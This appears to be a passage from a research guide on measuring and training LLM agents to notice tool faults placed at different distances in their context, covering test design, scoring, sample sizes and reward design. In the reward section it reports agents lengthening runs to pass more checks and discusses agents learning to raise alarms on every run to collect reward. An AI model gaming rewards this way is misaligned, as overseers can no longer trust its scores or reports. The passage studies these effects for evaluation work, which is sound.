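Suppose the shop from the first section asks an agent for eight figures, one of which is the March refund total. When the agent lists the tables it can use, one result includes the line "refunds table last synced 19 March". The agent doesn't need this line until it adds up the refunds two steps later. It should then query the live records or state that the total stops at 19 March. The tester can put the refund total near the start of the eight figures, so that the warning appears at step 5, or near the end, so that it appears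 at step 25.

The tester runs the agent to the decision step and saves a checkpoint, which must include the files and databases as well as the history. Replaying the agent's actions may not rebuild that state. In 15 of the 80 hand-checked cases, Lim and colleagues could not reproduce the error by replay and had to restore a saved snapshot of the phone.

Next, the tester adds filler to the saved history. The filler should go into existing tool results, because extra steps would change the step count. The table assumes 10,000 tokens of opening text, 600 tokens per step and a total of 80,000 tokens at the decision.

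| Warning arrives at | Filler before the warning | Filler after the warning | Distance to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 65,800 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Step 5 | 55,800 | 10,000 | 11,200 |
| Step 5 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 51,200 |
| Step 25 | 53,800 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Step 25 | 43,800 | 10,000 | 11,200 |
| Step 25 | 3,800 | 50,000 | 51,200 |

Within each step, the agent has done the same work and reads the same amount of text, and only the distance to the error signal changes. The two steps differ in the work done but have the same distances and total length. If agents notice the error less often at 51,200 tokens than at 1,200 in both steps, that would be an effect of distance. A difference between the steps at every distance would be an effect of the step.

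Matching the total length matters because a longer context could weaken every signal in it, regardless of position. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control for chat conversations. Replacing a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" raised its scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word to match the length of each original reply raised them by 0.068, so the gain did not come from shortening the conversation.

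When all contexts have the same total length, distance and relative position still change together. In an 80,000-token context, a warning 51,200 tokens back is at a relative position of 0.36. Repeating the test with 160,000 tokens would separate the two, because the same distance would put the warning at 0.68.

The filler should be ordinary tool output from similar runs and should contain no other warnings. In the retrieval tests described earlier, text that resembled the target did more harm than unrelated prose, so the choice of filler can determine the result. The tester should also keep the total below the length at which the harness starts to compact the history, and check that the warning appears in the exact text sent to the model. Every run should have the same number of steps left after the decision, for example 20, so that runs with a late fault don't fail because they run out of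 steps.

### Scoring the runs

Each of the six combinations needs a version without the fault, in which the table list has no warning. Agents report problems even when nothing is wrong, and they may do so more often in a long context. Suppose 70% of agents mention a problem at both 1,200 and 51,200 tokens, but the false-alarm rate is 10% at the short distance and 40% at the long one. The correction used earlier for Kraishan's trials gives real detection rates of 67% and 50%, a drop of 17 points despite identical raw scores.

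The tester then scores three outcomes separately. To score noticing, a judge who doesn't know the condition reads the agent's next words and looks for a mention of the missing days. To score action, a program checks whether the next calls query the live records. To score recovery, the tester checks whether the final report gives the right total or says it stops at 19 March.

A fourth measure can show whether the agent is still able to read the warning. The tester copies the run and asks the copy, for instance, when the refunds table was last synced. Because the question goes only to the copy, it can't prompt the agent in the main run. Li, Krishnan and Padman used separate questions in this way in 83 customer-service cases, where they had edited one field of a record so that the shop's or airline's policy required a different action. Four systems answered every question correctly but changed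 their action in only 22–57% of the cases.

If agents in the crossed test answered the side question correctly at every distance but mentioned the warning less often at 51,200 tokens, distance would have made them less likely to notice the warning unprompted, but no less able to read the text. If they noticed the warning equally often but recovered less often at step 25, the later step would have made the repair harder.

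### Whether the agent could have known

The crossed test always puts the warning in the context. In live runs, where the agent chooses its own tool calls, the evidence against a false result may never appear. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in airline and retail tasks with a simulated customer. A model faced a fault only in tasks it had already solved without one, so a failure could not simply mean the task was too hard. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

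In one type of fault, the tool reported a successful change to a booking but left the booking unchanged. The agent could discover this by rereading the booking. The table shows when each model saw the unchanged booking, relative to when it first used the supposed change, for example by telling the customer about it.

| Model | Runs | Before using it | After using it | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
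| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |

Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of the 141 runs. In 57 of the 101 they never saw the evidence, and in 27 they saw it only afterwards. The evidence was already in the context in only the remaining 17, so a study of overlooked signals should count only those runs. Counting all 101 would include runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro had not yet read the evidence it was supposed to have ignored.

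The order of events also depended on small details of the setup. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking, the evidence appeared in time in 0 of 115 runs, down from 54, and agents accepted the false message in all 115, up from 76. Filler could have a similar effect if agents check less when their context is long, as they did in LOCA-bench. A tester who saw more mistakes at long distances might then blame the agent's reading when the cause was fewer checks.

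Sorting live runs by whether the evidence arrived in time helps interpret them, but it doesn't make the groups comparable, because agents that chose to check may be more careful in general. He and colleagues treat such comparisons as descriptive. Putting the signal in a saved history avoids the problem, since every agent gets the same text.

Some faults cannot be used to test the effect of distance, even when the evidence arrives on time. In another SSCBench condition, the tool gave a false return date for a trip, and the outbound flight in the same result ruled that date out. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs, so moving the contradicting evidence further away could not lower the score.

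### Whether the fault fired

A planned fault may also never reach the agent. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed software between agents and their tools that could pass each result on unchanged, alter it, delay it or replace it with an error. They ran two open models in three agent frameworks on 25 tasks. In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on (12.2%), no fault occurred. In 17 of those, the agent called no tools and answered from memory. One such agent converted units without using the converter and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

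Across all runs, the average task score fell by 60% under faults, from 8.08 to 3.23. Excluding the 55 runs without a fault, it fell by 67%. Including such runs makes agents look more robust than they are, and in a test of position it would make results at different distances look more alike.

Even when faults do fire, agents may encounter different numbers of them. In this study, the average run had 8.6 fault events in one framework, 2.3 in another and 1.8 in the third, partly because the frameworks called tools at different rates. Comparing the frameworks therefore mixes how well each handles a fault with how many it faced. Dropping the runs without a fault doesn't fix this, and it can introduce a new bias, because an agent's choices determine which runs drop out.

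A test of position should also use a fault that fires only once. About 91% of the fault mix that Iannillo and colleagues used was permanent, meaning that the fault recurred on every matching call. Each retry then puts a new copy of the error at the end of the context, which erases the distance the tester set up. The log should confirm that the fault fired once, at the intended step.

Iannillo and colleagues also ran every task with the software in place but no faults. Completion rates were 95–100% in these runs and 93–100% without the software, so the software did not visibly reduce completion. The crossed test needs the same check for its filler. If agents fail more often in the versions without a warning than in the unedited runs, the filler is disrupting the task.

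### How many runs the test needs

Suppose agents recover in 80% of runs when the warning is close, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 65% at a long distance. The usual formula for the number of independent runs in each cell, where a cell is one combination of step and distance, is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The values $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ correspond to a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With $p_1 = 0.80$ and $p_2 = 0.65$, the formula gives

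$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.2275)}{0.15^2} \approx 135.2$$

This rounds up to 136 runs a cell, or 1,632 runs for each model across six cells with the fault and six without. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, takes 1,091 runs a cell. With 75 runs, as in LOCA-bench, a tester could reliably detect a fall from 80% only if it reached just under 60%.

The number of runs needed also depends on the question. If distance has the same effect at steps 5 and 25, the tester can combine the two halves of the table, and 68 runs a cell are enough. Detecting a difference in that effect between early and late faults takes more runs, about 247 a cell if recovery falls from 80% to 65% with distance for early faults but stays at 80% for late ones.

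The test needs more runs if some faults fail to fire. If 12.2% of the runs in each cell received no fault, a true fall of 15 points would show up as about 13, and the test would need roughly 170 runs per cell instead of 136.

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs from the same checkpoint are correlated because some checkpoints are easier than others. If that correlation were 0.3, 140 runs, ten from each of 14 checkpoints, would carry about as much information as 38 independent runs. Using many checkpoints with a few runs each is better. Running every checkpoint in every cell also recovers some of the lost information, because each checkpoint then serves as its own comparison.

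The analysis has to account for the same grouping. Lim and colleagues tested 18 models on the same 312 cases and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole cases instead of single runs. The advantage of injection over rewinding grew by 12.2 points from the earliest errors to the latest, but the 95% interval still ran from 4.1 to 20.8.

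## Training agents on faults placed at different depths

Developers can also train agents on the edited histories used to test whether distance matters. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training updates the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the training tasks contain faults at many distances from the decisions they should change, an agent might learn to use old error signals as well as recent ones.

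### Drawing a distance for each run

The procedure below resembles the crossed test in the previous section, but it draws the distance at random.

1. Run an agent on a task without faults. Save the history, files and databases just before a decision that a fault could affect.
2. Decide at random whether the run gets a fault. If it doesn't, use a harmless line of the same length in place of the error signal.
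3. Draw a distance $d$ and, separately, a total context length with room for it.
4. Insert the line into an earlier tool result. Add ordinary tool output or real extra turns until the line is $d$ tokens from the decision and the context has the chosen length.
5. Check that the line appears in the exact text the model will read.
6. Let the agent act until the task ends, several times from the same starting point.
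7. Score the attempts and update the model on what it wrote after the decision point.

A reasonable way to draw the distance is

$$d = d_{\min}\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}\right)^{u}$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With a minimum of 1,000 tokens and a maximum of 64,000, each doubling of the distance gets a sixth of the runs, and half of the faults lie within 8,000 tokens. Drawing evenly from the same range would put half of them beyond 32,500 tokens and fewer than 2% within 2,000. In the toy attention calculation earlier, the score a message needed grew with the logarithm of the context length, so equal steps on a logarithmic scale are a plausible guess at equal steps in difficulty.

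An agent might learn to recognise filler. Using real extra turns in some of the runs would make that harder.

The decision point should be one where the outcome is still uncertain. In *WEIR*, Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) trained agents by restoring saved states and starting new attempts from them. When they chose the states evenly in the household game ALFWorld, 41.2% of the new attempts began where success or failure was already nearly certain.

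Many training methods compare attempts within a group. In the common method GRPO, attempt $i$ with score $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R) + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average score and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. All the attempts in a group should have the same fault at the same distance. Otherwise the update would discourage everything the agent did in runs with distant faults, simply because those runs are harder.

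If every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from it. With eight attempts, this happens 17% of the time if the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts, but 85% of the time if it succeeds in 2%. Training could therefore start with short distances and raise the maximum as the agent improves. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe another solution. When most attempts at a task failed, they added a short written instruction to the context, ran the task again and kept the instruction for the update. When tested without these instructions, the resulting agents scored 7% to 58% higher than agents trained with ordinary GRPO.

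### Learning from text the model did not write

An agent reads tool results but does not write them, so this kind of training never asks the model to predict them. Su and colleagues write the probability of a run $\tau$ on a task $x$ as

$$\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y_k$ is the $k$-th token the model wrote. The text before it, $y_{<k}$, includes the tool results that had arrived by then. Tool results therefore affect the probability of each action but have no factor of their own. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule in *T1*, where they trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal. They marked the model's own tokens with a 1 and tool output tokens with a 0, and only the tokens marked 1 counted in the update.

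Suppose a result contains the line "refunds table last synced 19 March". In reinforcement learning, the model can learn to use this warning only if it responds to it in some attempts and those attempts score higher than the others. The update then changes the weights so that such warnings have more influence on later actions. Continued pre-training on long documents, by contrast, trains the model to predict every token.

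### What to reward

The simplest reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. This gives agents only a weak incentive to notice faults, because they often notice a fault and fail anyway, or miss it and succeed. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had six agents that operate desktop computers continue from histories containing a mistake. Averaged over the agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work and 12.2% when it did not, so a reward for success alone would have favoured noticing by only 3.4 percentage points.

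Those rates are rough, because the study's completion figures conflict. One agent passed more than 31% of its single runs, both when it noticed the error and when it didn't. But no agent passed more than 25.5% of the cases at any depth when one success in three tries was enough, which should not lower the pass rate.

A more detailed score can give partial credit. Yang and colleagues rewarded their agent with the number of checks its work passed, divided by 20. If one check required the refund report to state that the total stops at 19 March, handling the warning would add 0.05 to the reward. The risk is that agents keep lengthening their runs to pass more checks, as they did in experiments with a smaller model.

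A trainer could also pay the agent directly for flagging a fault, but this invites false alarms. Suppose a share $q$ of runs contains a fault, a correct flag earns $b$ and a false alarm costs $c$. An agent that raises an alarm in every run, without reading anything, gains on average

$$qb - (1-q)c$$

An agent that raises an alarm in every run should lose reward on average. If 70% of runs contain a fault, and the reward for a correct alarm and the penalty for a false one are both 0.2, it gains 0.08 a run and learns to always raise an alarm. If half of the runs contain a fault and the penalty is 0.3, with the reward still at 0.2, it loses 0.05 a run. In general, the penalty has to exceed $bq/(1-q)$, where $b$ is the reward for a correct alarm and $q$ is the fraction of runs with a fault. Some runs must be fault-free, because otherwise no alarm is ever false and no penalty can discourage guessing.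 These runs need the same mix of lengths and filler as the others, or the agent could learn that a long context signals a fault.

The trainer can make guessing harder by rewarding only flags that identify the actual problem. In live runs, the trainer must also check that the evidence arrived before the flag, to avoid rewarding a lucky guess. He and colleagues showed that this order can't be assumed.

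### Published training on tool faults

Researchers have trained agents on injected tool faults, but mostly on faults that call for an immediate response. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) randomly replaced up to 10% of tool results during training with a message that the current tool was unavailable. Low fault rates had little effect on the 3-billion-parameter model's final success, but at 10% it learned more slowly and less steadily. The experiment varied how often faults occurred but not their depth, since each message was the newest text when the agent next acted.

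*Bench2Robust* (2026) trains one model on failures that require it to retry, switch tools or recognize that nothing will work. It also describes an earlier project that left failed tool responses out of training and tested them only at the agent's first call, when the history is shortest. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) comes closer to the procedure above because it starts several recovery attempts from each saved error. A second model writes the error messages, so training doesn't need working tools.

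Even training without deliberately placed faults may improve recovery. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 191 saved histories containing tool-call errors. The trained model corrected the failed call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. The test scored only the next action, so it can't show whether the trained model was also better at using errors from much earlier.

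None of this work appears to control the distance between a fault and the decision it should change.

### Recovery training at several depths

Hu and colleagues came closest to training on varied depths. They used errors the agents had made themselves, such as counting ten award categories as nine and ordering nine trophies. They replayed failed runs to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error and had a model continue from there with no mention of the mistake.

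To make training examples, they gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B the same kind of history with a hint about the error, and made the hint more specific if the model failed. They kept the first continuation that completed the task, removed the hint and trained the model to reproduce the continuation. This produced 8,577 examples from 377 tasks. The table shows the model's results, in percent, on separate test tasks before and after training. The requirements score is the weighted share of a task's requirements that the agent met.

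| Steps after the error | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a problem, before training | 25.8 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Noticed a problem, after training | 41.5 | 37.0 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 30.8 | 29.0 |
| Requirements score, before training | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Requirements score, after training | 14.3 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 13.8 | 14.3 |

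Training raised the noticing rate by 13 to 17 points at every depth, but the rate still fell with depth. Between 0 and 25 steps after the error, it dropped 10.2 points before training and 12.5 points after training. The model completed no task from 20 or 25 steps after the error, before or after training. When it took over failed runs by Kimi-K3, a stronger commercial model, it completed more tasks than Kimi-K3 did up to 10 steps after the error, but not from 15 steps on.

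The researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. That copy noticed 23.6% of errors on average, compared with 19.9% for the original model and 35.2% for the copy trained on recoveries. So examples of recovery helped much more than examples of successful runs. But the researchers didn't train a copy only on errors that had just happened, so the experiment can't show whether the variety of depths mattered.

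The decline with depth is also hard to interpret. Depth here means steps, not tokens. The number of test cases fell from 602 at 0 steps to 231 at 25, because the later cases include only errors that had stayed hidden that long. The agents also kept only their latest 20 steps in context, so at 25 steps the screenshot of the original mistake was no longer in context.

Some of the gain in noticing errors could come from the model raising doubts more often in general. Every training example and test case contained an error, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. The judge also accepted any expressed doubt about the earlier work, even if it didn't name the actual mistake. After training, the model completed more tasks from a fresh start (24.5% instead of 9.2% on one benchmark), so any extra suspicion did little harm there, but those tasks began with no history to doubt.

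Hints could make this worse. Su and colleagues found that a model trained to match its own hinted answers learned to act confidently even when it lacked the information in the hint, and in the worst case performed worse than before training. Hu and colleagues deleted text that came from the hints, which reduces the risk. The risk is probably greatest at 25 steps, where the trained model may have to reproduce a diagnosis that its context no longer supports.

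### Rewarding attention to the history

Another approach rewards an agent for using its history, whether or not the history contains a fault. Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for when an agent loses track of its goal and earlier steps partway through a task. To find steps where this happens, they measured how uncertain the model was about its action compared with other attempts in the same situation. When its uncertainty was unusually high or low, the model tended to choose worse actions and focus less on the goal and history.

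At these steps only, the model earns an extra reward:

$$R = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(a \mid p, g, h, s) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid p, s)\big]$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the model's probabilities change when the goal and history are removed from the prompt. The full prompt contains instructions $p$, goal $g$, history $h$ and current observation $s$. A model could raise this reward by behaving strangely when the history is missing, so a penalty keeps its behaviour on the shortened prompt close to that of a reference model.

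A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way succeeded in 92.2% of ALFWorld tasks. The best competing method reached 86.7% and ordinary GRPO 72.8%. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, the figures were 69.0%, 65.0% and 56.8%.

These results don't show that the agent became better at noticing errors. The researchers did not inject faults, and the reward also rises if the agent pays more attention to its goal without paying more attention to old tool results. An agent that relies heavily on a wrong value in its history would earn the reward too. Training an agent to notice errors would require a way to distinguish using a warning from believing a mistake.

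### When training removes the history

A harness is most likely to delete distant faults, so a training run can go wrong without any obvious sign. In one of Yang and colleagues' training runs, the context budget did not match the length of the summaries the harness requested, and 98.3% of its attempts at a full summary failed. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had finished, their average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more of their runs hit the time limit, but training continued to produce runs and rewards.

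If the deleted text had included a warning, the update would have penalized agents for ignoring something they could not read. Counting turns would not be enough to detect this, because the average also doubled, from about 10 to 21, in the researchers' most successful run, while scores rose. The procedure above therefore checks the exact text the model will read.

Discarding slow runs can also remove distant faults from training. To save time, Yang and colleagues started more runs than they needed and cancelled the slowest. In one measured step, they cancelled 48 of 561. Runs with long contexts would probably be among the slowest. If a quarter of the runs had the most distant faults and all the cancelled runs came from that quarter, training would lose about a third of the runs with those faults. A trainer should therefore record fault distances both for the runs that start and for those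 that reach the update.

### A comparison that would isolate depth

No published experiment appears to compare training on nearby faults with training on distant ones while keeping everything else the same. Such a comparison would need at least three copies of one model, trained on the same tasks, the same number of tokens and the same range of context lengths.

| Training | Faults |
|---|---|
| Long contexts only | None |
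| Nearby faults | All within 1,000 tokens of the decision |
| Varied faults | 1,000 to 64,000 tokens from the decision |

The first copy shows how much ordinary practice with long contexts helps, and the second shows how much practice with faults helps, regardless of where the faults are. The tester would then run all three copies on the crossed test, using kinds of fault that did not appear in training.

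The important comparison is how much recovery drops between short and long distances, not the overall recovery rate. Suppose the copy trained on nearby faults recovers from 80% of faults at 1,200 tokens and 65% at 51,200, while the copy trained on varied faults recovers from 80% and 75%. If the copy trained only on long contexts also drops by about 15 points, training at varied depths has helped beyond what long-context practice provides. If it drops by only 5 points, long contexts alone could explain the improvement. As in the crossed test, the tester would also have to correct for false alarms at each distance.

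Distinguishing a 15-point drop from a 5-point drop would take about 577 independent runs for each copy at each distance, by the formula in the previous section. The tester should also train each copy several times from different random starting points, because agents trained on the same data can differ by a few points.
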